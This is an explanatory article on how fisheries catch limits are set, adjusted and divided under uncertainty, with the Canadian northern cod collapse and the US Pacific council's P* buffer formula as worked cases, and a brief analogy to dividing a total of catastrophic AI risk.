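# Fisheries harvest control rules and the division of an uncertain total, with their application to catastrophic AI risk

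## How a catch limit is set, adjusted and divided

A total allowable catch (TAC) is the most that all fishers together may take from a fish stock in a given period, usually a year. A stock is a fish population that managers treat as one unit, such as the cod of the Barents Sea. Governments and international fisheries commissions set a TAC for each stock they manage this way, then divide it into quota shares for countries, fishing areas, fleets or individual holders.

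Nobody can count the fish in a stock. They live out of sight and cross borders, and their numbers also change for reasons unrelated to fishing. Yet managers have to set a catch limit in tonnes before the season opens. If the limit is too high for several years running, too few adults may remain to replace the catch, and if it is too low, fishers lose income needlessly. Since the 1990s many managers have dealt with this by agreeing in advance on a formula that turns each new estimate of the stock into a catch limit.

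### Estimating a stock

The estimate comes from a stock assessment, a statistical model that scientists fit to catch records, research surveys and facts about the species' biology, such as growth rate and age at maturity. One common input is the catch per unit of effort, for example the kilograms of fish in each haul of the net. Scientists often assume that this number rises and falls with the stock, but better gear can increase the catch per haul even while the stock shrinks.

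Two results of the assessment matter for the catch limit. Spawning biomass, written B, is the total weight of fish in the stock that are old enough to breed. Fishing mortality, written F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish. F is an instantaneous rate, like continuously compounded interest, so it differs from the percentage caught. If nothing else added or killed fish during the year, fishing at rate F would remove a fraction 1 − e^(−F) of the stock, or 18% at F = 0.2 and 63% at F = 1. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on north-east Atlantic fisheries, points out in *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) that managers control only F directly. They influence B through F, and in any single year natural variation can outweigh the effect of fishing.

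The estimates of B are rough. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, compared older biomass estimates for 230 stocks with the latest assessments' estimates for the same years. The figure for a given year changed by a factor of 1.40 on average. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska the factor was 1.49, far outside the margins of error that the individual models had reported. Older assessments tended to overstate the biomass of overfished stocks, and many of them showed a recovery that disappeared in later assessments. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary on the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) stress that the older figures for sustainably fished stocks held up more or less well. Because the latest figures are also estimates, the comparison measures how far scientists revised their figures, and the distance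 of either figure from the true biomass remains unknown.

### Reference points

Managers assess a stock by comparing its estimated biomass or fishing mortality with a reference point, a value set in advance. Many reference points are based on maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely. An unfished stock has filled its habitat and on average gains no more weight than it loses, while a severely depleted one has too few adults to gain much. Surplus growth, the weight gained beyond what is lost, peaks somewhere between the two, and a fishery at MSY catches that peak surplus. F_MSY is the fishing mortality that produces MSY, and B_MSY is the corresponding average biomass.

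Managers use three kinds of reference points. A limit is a value to avoid. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority's *Tropical Rock Lobster Harvest Strategy* (2025) uses the standard wording, which defines the limit as the point beyond which managers regard the risk to the stock as unacceptably high. A target is the value that managers try to reach on average. A trigger is a value at which they begin to act. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* (2016) typically places it between the target and the limit, so that action starts before the stock is in danger.

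For its southern and eastern fishery for scalefish and sharks, AFMA (2024) expresses all of these as percentages of the spawning biomass that the stock would have without fishing. The default limit is 20%, and the default for B_MSY is 40%. The target is 1.2 times B_MSY, or 48%, because a somewhat larger stock is cheaper to fish and yields more profit. These values are partly conventions. In a technical paper, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) concedes that reference points are often arbitrary and known only approximately, with a poorly defined error. ICES considers those it derives from MSY valid for only five to ten years, because ocean conditions change.

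### The hockey-stick rule

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns the latest estimate or indicator of a stock into a catch limit. The standard form looks like a hockey stick on a graph, with a sloping line that meets a flat one. It has three cases:

- If B is at or above the trigger, F = F_target.
- If B lies between the limit and the trigger, F = F_target × (B − B_limit) / (B_trigger − B_limit).
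- If B is at or below the limit, F = 0.

In the middle case, the fraction falls from one at the trigger to zero at the limit, so permitted fishing declines linearly as the stock shrinks. Managers then apply F to the estimated stock to get a catch in tonnes.

AFMA's version sets the limit at 20% of unfished biomass, the trigger at 35% and the target at 48%. F stays constant between the trigger and the target because even a perfectly measured stock would drift above and below its target from year to year, and cutting fishing at every dip would make catches fluctuate needlessly.

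Other managers draw the slope differently. In the ICES rule, F below the trigger equals F_MSY × B / B_trigger, so the line slopes towards zero fishing at zero biomass and F falls more gently. For a stock below its limit, ICES advises a catch that would bring the stock back above the limit within the forecast period, or zero if no catch would. Scientists at the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) proposed a rule for jack mackerel that sets the TAC to zero as soon as the forecast biomass falls below the limit. The European Union's 2008 plan for North Sea cod still permitted an F of 0.2 below the limit, half the rate for a healthy stock, according to *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, 2016), a survey of such rules.

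### A worked example

Suppose scientists estimate the unfished spawning biomass of a stock at 100,000 tonnes. Managers set the limit at 20,000 tonnes, the trigger at 40,000 tonnes and the target F at 0.2. A northern fleet holds 50% of the quota, a southern fleet 30% and an island fleet 20%. For simplicity, the boats catch only adult fish, and births, growth and natural deaths during the year cancel out.

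This year's assessment gives a biomass of 50,000 tonnes. That is above the trigger, so F = 0.2, the boats may take 18.1% of the stock, and the TAC rounds to 9,100 tonnes. If the assessment had been 30% lower, at 35,000 tonnes, the stock would be between the limit and the trigger, so F would be 0.2 × (35,000 − 20,000) / (40,000 − 20,000) = 0.15. The boats could then take 13.9% of the stock, and the TAC would be 4,900 tonnes.

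| | First estimate | Estimate 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning biomass (tonnes) | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Fishing mortality F | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Share of the stock caught | 18.1% | 13.9% |
| TAC (tonnes) | 9,100 | 4,900 |
| Northern fleet, 50% | 4,550 | 2,450 |
| Southern fleet, 30% | 2,730 | 1,470 |
| Island fleet, 20% | 1,820 | 980 |

A 30% fall in the estimate cuts the TAC by 46%. At a constant F of 0.2, the TAC would fall by 30%, to about 6,300 tonnes. The rest of the cut comes from the slope, which lowers F. With the gentler ICES slope, F would be 0.175 and the TAC about 5,600 tonnes.

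Suppose that, in the same example, the assessment gives 50,000 tonnes but the sea holds only 35,000. The fleets stay within their quotas but take 9,100 tonnes, or 26% of the fish. That corresponds to an F of 0.30, twice the 0.15 that the rule would have allowed for a stock of that size. An error of this size is not unusual. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.43, close to the average revision that Edgar and colleagues found. Managers discover the mistake only when a later assessment corrects it, and for overfished stocks that correction tends to come late.

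### Size, adjustment and division

The table depends on three decisions about how large the total is, how it changes with new evidence, and who gets which share. Different people can make them at different times and on different grounds.

The size of the total depends on the reference points and on how much risk managers will tolerate, and setting it is only partly a scientific question. Kvamsdal and colleagues separate limit reference points, which reflect scientific thresholds, from precautionary ones, which reflect a policy choice about risk. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Harvest strategy policy guidelines* call for stocks to stay above the limit at least 90% of the time, while ICES works with a probability of at least 95%. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) covers simulations of more than 80 control rules on three stocks with contrasting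 biology. In these simulations, biomass reference points and uncertainty buffers, which are cuts in the catch limit to allow for error in the estimate, both reduced the risk of overfishing but also lowered the expected catch.

The control rule adjusts the catch limit, and the size of the adjustment depends on the rule's slope, its data and any limit on sudden change. The usual alternative is to negotiate a new quota after every assessment, which Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* describes as costly and politically difficult. Kvamsdal and colleagues compare managers who adopt a rule to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to temptation later. Managers can still set a rule aside, as Norway and Russia did when they agreed on the 2009 TAC for Northeast Arctic cod. The two countries jointly manage the stock under a rule that limits changes in the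 catch to 10% a year. The 2008 TAC was 430,000 tonnes, so the rule allowed at most 473,000 tonnes for 2009, which was also the ICES advice. They agreed on 525,000 tonnes.

These brakes keep incomes steady but can delay a necessary cut. In the worked example, a 10% brake would have held the TAC at 8,190 tonnes when the formula gave 4,900. The cod rule avoids this by lifting the brake when the spawning stock is below its precautionary level. AFMA's brake is looser, at 50% a year, and applies only where it poses no significant risk to the stock.

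Dividing a catch limit is a separate matter from setting it, because biology does not determine each fleet's share. Even a total that everybody accepts can be hard to divide. For 2025, ICES advised that the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom take no more than 15,511 tonnes of Northern Shelf cod. In the agreed record of their talks, published by the UK government, the three parties noted that it was difficult to translate this total into catch limits for four management areas. Division also affects whether the rule works, because a country that applies a careful rule to its own boats achieves little if foreign boats take most of the fish. The Australian Department of Agriculture suggests that a national rule for a shared stock works best when Australian boats take more than 60% of the catch, and is unlikely to be appropriate when they take less than 30%.

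### The precautionary approach

Fixing limits and responses in advance became an international norm in 1995. That August, a UN conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement, a treaty on fish that migrate over long distances or straddle national waters and the high seas. It entered into force in 2001. In October 1995, the FAO's member states unanimously adopted the voluntary *Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries*, which covers fisheries everywhere. Both followed the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that incomplete scientific knowledge should not be a reason to postpone protecting the environment.

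Article 6 of the agreement (United Nations 1995) requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the working method in Annex II grew out of a working group in the spring of 1994 and technical papers from the FAO. States are to set limit and target reference points for each stock and use them to trigger action agreed beforehand. They must keep the risk of exceeding a limit "very low", which the annex does not define numerically. Where information is poor, they should base provisional reference points on similar, better-known stocks and monitor the fishery more closely until they can replace those points.

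Annex II also changed the role of MSY, the classic target of fisheries management. It makes F_MSY the minimum standard for a limit, so that rate becomes a ceiling for stocks that are not already overfished. Kvamsdal and colleagues regard these provisions as the real start of harvest control rules at the global level, though they note that the scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission had already adopted a similar approach.

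### Known error and deep uncertainty

"Uncertain" covers two situations that call for different responses. In the simpler one, the estimate may be wrong but the pattern of its errors is known. Suppose long experience with the stock in the example showed that the true biomass scatters around the estimate in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly 30% either way. If the estimate were 50,000 tonnes, there would be a 23% chance that the stock was below its 40,000-tonne trigger and about one chance in 900 that it was below its 20,000-tonne limit. Managers could decide what chance they would accept and lower the TAC to match. Regulators in the United States compute their buffers from probabilities in this way.

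Deep uncertainty is harder to handle. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, uses the term for cases in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. If one group of scientists puts the stock at 50,000 tonnes and another at 15,000, because they disagree about whether catch rates track the number of fish, the hockey stick gives a TAC of 9,100 tonnes or of zero. Averaging the two estimates would give a catch of about 3,800 tonnes, but it would treat both models as equally likely, which neither group believes. Even if the scientists agreed on a model, a fleet with debts to pay this year and a village that expects to fish for another century could still disagree about how much risk to take.

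For such cases Lempert and colleagues recommend policies that do reasonably well across many plausible models, rather than a policy that is best under one of them. They note that robust policies are often adaptive, changing as evidence comes in. A control rule is already adaptive, and scientists can test it against many models at once, as the whaling commission's scientists did on simulated populations. A fishery can involve both kinds of uncertainty. A model's margins of error cover only the known kind, and the Gulf of Alaska cod revisions show how much uncertainty they can leave out.

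Anyone dividing a total of catastrophic AI risk would face the same three decisions under deep uncertainty. The total is the probability of catastrophic harm from AI that a society would accept over a set period, to be divided among the sources of that risk. People disagree about how large it should be and how much of it existing systems already use up, and the limits proposed in 2026 for frontier AI (the most capable systems) came before either question was settled. Fisheries managers have spent decades setting and dividing totals they could not measure, and have sometimes failed. FAO guidance recommends the precautionary approach for situations in which at least partial reversibility is highly likely. A depleted fish stock can regrow if fishing stops in time, but a catastrophe caused by AI might be irreversible.

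## Northern cod: a stock estimate treated as fact

Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. People have fished it since about 1481, and for at least four centuries it was the economic foundation of settlement on that coast. From 1977 the Canadian government managed it with a cautious target and a formula that turned each stock assessment into a catch limit. The assessments were far too high, the boats took about twice the intended share of the fish, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery. It lifted the moratorium in 2024.

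### A cautious target

Foreign trawlers had already depleted the stock once. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, of which Canadian boats took only about 120,000, and fell to about 140,000 tonnes in 1978. The first TACs, in the early 1970s, were so high that the fleets could not reach them, and fishing mortality approached 1.0.

In 1977 Canada extended its fishing jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles and cut the foreign allocations. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by three government scientists (Baird, Bishop and Murphy 1991), describes what followed. Managers chose a fishing mortality of 0.16, which they expected to rebuild the spawning biomass to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. This was 80% of F0.1, a common reference point in the 1970s and 1980s. F0.1 is the rate at which one more unit of fishing effort adds a tenth as much catch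 as the first unit would add in an unfished stock. For northern cod it was about 0.2, an annual harvest of 18% of the stock. In 1983 scientists thought the spawning stock had reached its target, and from 1984 they based their advice on F0.1 itself. TACs in the mid-1980s were roughly 260,000 tonnes.

Signs of trouble in the official figures first appeared in late 1988. The fisheries minister appointed a review panel. Its report, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), concluded that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the intended rate.

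| | 1987 assessment | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass of cod aged four and over, 1986 (tonnes) | 1.5 million | about 0.9 million |
| Fishing mortality | 0.21 | above 0.4 |
| Catch at the target rate (tonnes) | 266,000 to 290,000 for 1988 | 125,000 for 1989 |

By these figures, the 1987 assessment overstated the stock by about two-thirds. *Fisheries Depletion and Collapse*, a case study by Hauge, Cleeland and Wilson for the International Risk Governance Council, cites reassessments that put the error as high as 100%.

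### Why the assessment erred

The scientists estimated the size of the stock from catches. Once all the cod born in one year (a year class) have died, their original number is roughly the number caught plus an allowance for natural deaths. That sum is incomplete for year classes still in the sea, so the scientists had to assume what share of the stock the fleet had caught in the latest year. In Harris's example, a catch of 150,000 tonnes implies a stock of 600,000 tonnes if the boats took 25% of it, and 1 million tonnes if they took 15%.

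To choose the rate, the scientists looked for the value that made the reconstructed stock follow an independent index of abundance. They had two such indices, the catch rate of the offshore trawlers and a Canadian research survey that began in 1978, and both covered only a short period.

A catch rate can mislead because gear improves and because trawlers do not fish at random. Suppose cod fill 100 patches of seabed, then disappear from 50 of them. The trawlers move to the other 50 and catch as much per hour as before, while a research vessel that tows across the whole area finds half as many fish. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. They often write the catch rate as U = qB^β, where B is biomass and q is the catching power of the gear. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. If β is 0.3, an 80% fall in the stock lowers the catch rate by only 38%.

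Hauge and colleagues report that northern cod gathered in fewer and smaller areas before the collapse, and the offshore fleet kept making good catches there. Crews were also learning the grounds and buying better equipment, which raised catchability, q, as well. Between 1978 and 1985 their catch rate more than tripled. The stock was growing in those years, but more slowly than the catch rate suggested. Harris's panel tested this by repeating the calibration without the early years of the trawler data. With the full series from 1978, the estimate of fishing mortality in 1988 was 0.34. It was 0.48 when the series began in 1982 and 0.45 when it began in 1987. Including the early years, when the fleet was improving fastest, had made fishing mortality look lower than it was.

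Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) count the misleading catch rate among the main causes of the error. Shelton's *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* (2005) is more sceptical of the standard account and points out that analysts had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data.

The research survey always gave a lower estimate of the stock than the trawlers' catch rate. According to Baird and colleagues, the assessors usually settled on a figure midway between the two because they saw no reason to give either more weight. Averaging is reasonable when both indices scatter at random around the true value, but one of these was biased, so the average kept half the bias.

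Then the 1986 survey gave a far higher estimate than earlier surveys. A stock of slow-growing fish could not have increased that much in a year, so the scientists looked for reasons to doubt the low surveys of 1984 and 1985. They found that the bottom water had been unusually cold and that the survey's estimates for lightly fished flatfish had dropped too. They concluded that the cold had kept fish away from the survey nets, and they gave the 1986 figure great influence in the 1987 assessment. Later data showed that the 1986 survey was the anomaly. Harris's panel thought a change in the survey's timing had probably caused it.

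Each new year of catches replaced part of the assumption about recent fishing with a count, so the estimates for earlier years kept changing. Ordinary error would have raised them as often as it lowered them, but the northern cod estimates were revised down, and the 1990 assessment lowered the 1987 figure and those before it. Scientists call a run of revisions in one direction a retrospective pattern. When the revisions are downward, the newest estimate is probably too high as well. A working group that the Canadian advisory committee formed in 1986 found the same tendency to overestimate in its assessments of several north-west Atlantic stocks. The catch advice for northern cod did not allow for this tendency.

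The gap between the survey and the catch rate was visible in every assessment, and inshore fishers, who were catching less, openly doubted the official account. Harris thought scientists didn't treat those doubts as a warning because they were strongly committed to the belief that the F0.1 strategy was working. Hauge and colleagues note that several scientists believe nobody could have foreseen the collapse earlier with the data and knowledge of the time. That may be true of the collapse itself, even though there were reasons to doubt the official account.

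### From the estimate to the catch

The formula multiplied the estimated stock by a fixed harvest rate. It had no uncertainty buffer and no hockey-stick trigger. An estimate that was two-thirds too high therefore made the catch limit too high by the same proportion.

The arithmetic of the first section gives a rough idea of the effect, assuming all cod aged four and over are equally easy to catch. At F = 0.2, a stock of 1.5 million tonnes yields a catch of about 272,000 tonnes. If the stock is actually 900,000 tonnes, that catch is 30% of the fish and F is 0.36. The catch records left out fish discarded at sea, which Harris's panel thought could easily exceed 30,000 tonnes. Adding 30,000 tonnes to the catch brings F to 0.41, close to what the panel found.

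Managers had also raised the target from 0.16 to 0.2 because they mistakenly believed the spawning stock had recovered, so the same kind of error entered the catch limit twice. A trigger would not have helped while the estimates were well above it, but it could have helped from 1989, when the scientists had a much lower estimate and no agreed rule obliged the minister to act on it.

### The cuts of 1989 to 1992

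The revised assessment of early 1989 implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes at the target rate. The government set the TAC at 235,000 tonnes, only about a tenth below the level of the mid-1980s. Scientists projected that a catch of that size would leave the biomass about the same at the start of 1990 as a year earlier, so the government gave up rebuilding the stock in order to soften the cut. Fleets reported catching about 250,000 tonnes in 1989, twice the advised amount.

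Harris's panel, reporting in February 1990, called for an immediate cut in fishing mortality from at least 0.45 to 0.30 or less, and then to 0.20 as soon as feasible. It considered but rejected closing the fishery, because Newfoundland had no other resource fishers could turn to while the cod recovered. The panel accepted that the cuts could be made in stages if necessary, but warned that recovery would take more than a decade even if mortality dropped to 0.20 at once. It also judged that nothing drastic had yet happened to the biomass. Although the panel had exposed the overestimate, it still thought there was time for a compromise two years before the fishery closed.

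Two years before the collapse, according to Hauge and colleagues, managers listened to the offshore fleet's representatives, who were still optimistic, and set a quota at twice the recommended level. Judith Chisholm, in a report for the Marine Institute of Memorial University of Newfoundland, argues that the public wrongly blamed the scientists, and that weak science made it easier for the government to promote economic and political policies that led to overfishing. The two explanations are compatible, because an uncertain estimate let ministers choose the less painful figure, and after years of high quotas the fishery had more boats and processing plants than the stock could support. Harris had described how every licence and boat loan adds to the pressure to catch more fish.

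Delay made the problem worse because a TAC in tonnes takes a growing share of a shrinking stock. A catch of 235,000 tonnes is 26% of a stock of 900,000 tonnes and 39% of a stock of 600,000.

The minister closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. By then the population had fallen by as much as 95% since the early 1960s (Hutchings 2022, *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*). Between 30,000 and 40,000 people lost their jobs, about a tenth of the working population. The minister's press release included a graph projecting that the stock would grow roughly tenfold by 1994, enough to reopen the inshore fishery that spring. Hutchings, who worked at the department's laboratory in St. John's after the closure, learned from a senior official that nobody had reviewed the projection. When government scientists criticised it at a meeting in Ottawa, they were told it was too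 late because it was already in the minister's briefing material.

### Cold water and natural mortality

In 1992 the department attributed the collapse mainly to ecological factors, above all to very cold water in 1991, though its scientific advisers had not quantified the effect. Hutchings and his colleague Ransom Myers checked the temperature records and found unusually cold water near the surface, but not from 50 metres down to the seabed. Older records indicate that longer and colder periods between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries did no comparable damage to catches. Hutchings concludes that overfishing was the main cause, but allows that the cold may have done more harm than usual because the stock was already so small.

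The department's current model gives natural deaths a larger role. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which 92% of the fish die within a year. The cod's main prey, a small fish called capelin, collapsed in 1991, and the department links periods of high natural mortality to its scarcity. Natural deaths are hard to distinguish from unrecorded catches, since neither appears in the landings, but the model makes some allowance for underreporting.

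The timing limits how much natural mortality can explain. In the same model, fishing killed more of these older cod than natural causes did for most of the 1950s to the 1980s, and the overestimates of the 1980s came before natural deaths peaked. High natural mortality can help explain why the collapse was so fast and why the stock kept falling until 1995, three years after the closure. The old assessments were also flawed in assuming a constant natural death rate.

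A study of five centuries of catch records suggests that the fishery could have remained viable if managers had taken a longer view decades earlier, Owens reports in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*.

### The stock in 2026

The minister had forecast recovery for 1994, but it took about three decades. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years of the moratorium. F was between 0.15 and 0.35 from 1998 to 2002, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, and in some years this was enough to hold back recovery.

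Canada now sorts stocks into three zones. For northern cod, the Critical Zone lies below 40% of B_MSY, the Cautious Zone between 40% and 80%, and the Healthy Zone above 80%. In October 2023, scientists lowered the upper limit of the Critical Zone. The old limit had been roughly 40% higher than the new one. Their estimates of the stock's size since 1983 barely changed, but under the new limit Fisheries and Oceans Canada found that the stock had been out of the Critical Zone since 2016. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024 with a TAC of 18,000 tonnes. The government raised the TAC to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and to 59,000 tonnes in 2026 (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

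The 2026 assessment puts the spawning biomass at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000, up from 284,000 in 2022. That is 2.3 times the limit, and the department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the Healthy Zone. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the label more to lowered reference points than to additional fish. The department's scientists partly agree, writing that the stock's status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass justifies. If the limit were still 40% higher, the 2026 estimate would be 1.6 times the limit, short of the factor of two that marks the Healthy Zone. But the biomass estimate has nearly doubled in four years, so the lower reference points explain only part of the improvement.

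The retrospective pattern has also returned, in the opposite direction. In 2025 the department found that its model was underestimating spawning biomass. Fishers were returning fewer tags from marked cod than scientists expected from the rising catches, and the tag data disagreed with the surveys and landings. The assessors removed the pattern by leaving out all tagging data since 2020. They do not know why the returns fell, and they describe the exclusion as an interim measure.

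The 2026 TAC corresponds to a harvest rate of 12%, below the 18% target of the 1980s. Oceana Canada calculates that the recreational fishery and an allocation to foreign fleets bring total removals above 65,000 tonnes. For a catch of about that size, the department's projections give a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance that it will be back in the Critical Zone. The larger TAC let the government change the shares without reducing any of the main groups' tonnage. The inshore fleet's share fell from 80% to 70% while its quota rose from 30,400 to 41,300 tonnes, and the midshore and offshore fleets' quota roughly tripled.

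Northern cod now has a limit and an upper boundary, but scientists have not yet defined a maximum fishing rate or a target. According to a *Question Period Note* (2026) prepared for the minister in June, Fisheries and Oceans Canada was still developing a precautionary framework for the stock with a working group of stakeholders. Until they agree on one, the minister decides each year how much of the estimated stock the fleets may catch.

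## United States: catch limits reduced in proportion to uncertainty

When Canadian scientists cut their estimate of northern cod in 1989, the fisheries minister could still set a catch limit nearly twice as high as their figures implied. American fisheries managers lost that option after Congress renewed the Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act, the main federal fisheries law, in 2006 and made annual catch limits compulsory. Eight regional councils draw up the limits, and none may exceed the level its own scientific committee recommends. According to Ralston and Punt, in *Some aspects of scientific uncertainty in west coast stock assessments*, the committees must also allow for uncertainty in their estimates.

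The councils had until 2011 to comply. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off Washington, Oregon and California, adopted a formula that converts the uncertainty of an estimate and a chosen level of risk into a percentage cut in the catch.

### Three limits

The overfishing limit (OFL) is the catch that would result from fishing the current stock at F_MSY. Any larger catch legally counts as overfishing. The acceptable biological catch (ABC) is the OFL minus a buffer for scientific uncertainty. The annual catch limit (ACL), the American equivalent of a TAC, may equal the ABC or be lower. The ACL covers all fish killed by fishing, including dead discards and fish caught for research.

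| Limit | What it allows for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OFL | Nothing: it is the estimate itself | Scientific committee |
| ABC | Error in the estimate | Scientific committee, using the council's chosen level of risk |
| ACL | Depleted stocks, economic and ecological concerns, imperfect control of the catch | Council, with the National Marine Fisheries Service |

For canary rockfish in 2027, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) lists an OFL of 694 tonnes, an ABC of 643 tonnes and, under the rules then in force, an ACL of 606 tonnes.

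The buffer between the OFL and the ABC depends on two numbers. Sigma (σ) measures how far the estimated OFL is likely to be from the true one, and the scientists on the committee determine it. P* (pronounced "P-star") is the probability that the ABC will exceed the true OFL, and the council decides how high a probability to accept. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, call the choice of sigma a purely technical issue and the choice of P* a policy decision. Before the reform, the Pacific council made a single adjustment for both scientific error and imperfect control of the catch, which made it hard to tell how much of a cut was due to each.

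The people who choose P* often have a stake in its value. In 2022, representatives of commercial or recreational fishing held 54 of the 72 appointed seats on the eight councils (Satterthwaite 2023, *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*). The Pacific council's plan for groundfish (fish that live on or near the seabed) caps P* at 0.45, so the formula always produces some buffer.

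### The P* formula

The method assumes that the ratio of the true OFL to the estimated OFL follows a lognormal distribution with a median of one, so the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The true limit is therefore as likely to be above the estimate as below it, and the estimate is as likely to be twice the true limit as half of it.

The committee needs a multiplier m such that a catch of m × OFL has a probability P* of exceeding the true limit:

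- The catch exceeds the true limit when true OFL / estimated OFL < m.
- Taking logarithms, this happens when ln(true OFL / estimated OFL) < ln m.
- The left-hand side has a mean of zero and standard deviation σ, so the probability is P* when ln m / σ = z(P*). Here z(P*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share P* of the area below it.
- Therefore m = exp(σ × z(P*)), and ABC = m × OFL.

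For P* = 0.45, z is −0.126. In 2010 the council adopted a sigma of 0.36 for its best-studied stocks, which gives a multiplier of exp(−0.045) = 0.956 and reduces an OFL of 10,000 tonnes to an ABC of about 9,560 tonnes. The sigma of 1.44 it adopted for its least-studied stocks gives a multiplier of 0.834 and an ABC of about 8,345 tonnes. The table also includes the corresponding sigmas in use now, 0.5 and 2.0.

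| P* | σ = 0.36 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.44 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.45 | 9,558 | 9,391 | 8,345 | 7,778 |
| 0.40 | 9,128 | 8,810 | 6,943 | 6,025 |
| 0.05 | 5,531 | 4,394 | 936 | 373 |

*ABC in tonnes for an OFL of 10,000 tonnes.*

At P* = 0.5, z is zero and the multiplier is one, whatever the value of sigma, because half of the bell curve lies below its centre however wide the curve is. A council that accepted an even chance of overfishing would therefore allow the full estimate to be caught, even from a stock it knew almost nothing about. The further below 0.5 the council sets P*, the more a given rise in sigma lowers the ABC. Raising sigma from 0.36 to 2.0 lowers it by 19% at P* = 0.45 and by 93% at P* = 0.05.

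By international standards, 45% is a high risk, because the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement treats F_MSY as a limit that states should have only a "very low" risk of exceeding. US rules on killing marine mammals are also more cautious. Ralston and colleagues note that regulators must base their threshold for action on the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate. Fisheries councils prefer a P* near 0.5, perhaps because accepting a one-in-twenty risk would more than halve the catch even for a well-studied stock, as the last row of the table shows.

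P* also measures only how often the ABC is too high, not by how much. At P* = 0.45 and σ = 0.5, there is a 7% chance that the ABC is more than twice the true OFL. At σ = 2.0 that chance is 32%, although P* is the same. How long errors last also matters. If the error in each assessment were independent, a given stock's ABC would be too high in 45% of years. If errors lasted for decades, the same 45% of stocks would have too high an ABC every year, and they could decline a long way before anybody noticed.

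### Measuring sigma

A stock assessment includes a margin of error, but Ralston and colleagues found it too narrow to use because it reflects only how precisely the data determine the estimate if the model is right. For Pacific whiting, one of the council's best-studied stocks, 15 assessments over 18 years gave estimates of the 1985 spawning biomass ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Between assessments, scientists had changed the model's structure, the values they assumed for biological traits, and the data they included.

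They therefore measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed. They collected 81 full assessments of 17 data-rich stocks, leaving out routine updates because the rules restricted how far an update could depart from the previous assessment. For each stock and year, they averaged the logarithms of the available biomass estimates and recorded each logarithm's deviation from that average. For example, if two assessments estimated a stock's biomass in the same year at 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes, the deviations would be −0.20 and +0.20.

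The standard deviation across all 17 stocks was 0.358, rounded to 0.36. That corresponds to a typical error of about 37%, twice the 18% that the latest assessments reported on average. The standard deviation for individual stocks ranged from 0.10 for darkblotched rockfish to 0.92 for shortspine thornyhead. The thornyhead assessment reported a 9% margin of error, one of the two smallest, but the estimates for that stock had changed more than those for any other, largely because of new information about which sizes of fish the gear catches.

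Other ways of measuring the disagreement were also reasonable. Before pooling, the chosen method gave an average of 0.337 across stocks. Comparing every pair of assessments gave 0.382, and treating the latest assessment as the best estimate gave 0.307. At P* = 0.45, the highest and lowest values produce buffers of 4.7% and 3.8%. Lowering P* from 0.45 to 0.40 would have doubled the buffer, so the policy choice of P* mattered far more than the technical choice of method.

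Ralston and colleagues described 0.36 as a lower bound. Successive assessments use much of the same data, so they tend to agree more than independent studies would. The measure also assumed that scientists knew F_MSY almost exactly, and it left out forecasting errors, which matter because the council sets limits for future years.

*Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019), a paper prepared for the council, notes that the earlier work had used past biomass as a stand-in. Scientists replaced it with a calculation based on projected biomass and OFLs. The council then adopted higher sigmas that also rise each year, because projections become more uncertain over time (National Marine Fisheries Service, 2019). The default sigma for the best-studied stocks is now 0.5, which raises the buffer at P* = 0.45 from 4.4% to 6.1%.

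### Poor data and old data

The council sorts stocks into three categories by how much data scientists have. Category 1 stocks have plenty, usually including catches, growth rates, the ages or lengths of the fish, and an index of abundance. Category 2 stocks have a moderate amount. Category 3 stocks have so little that scientists often have to estimate the OFL from past catches.

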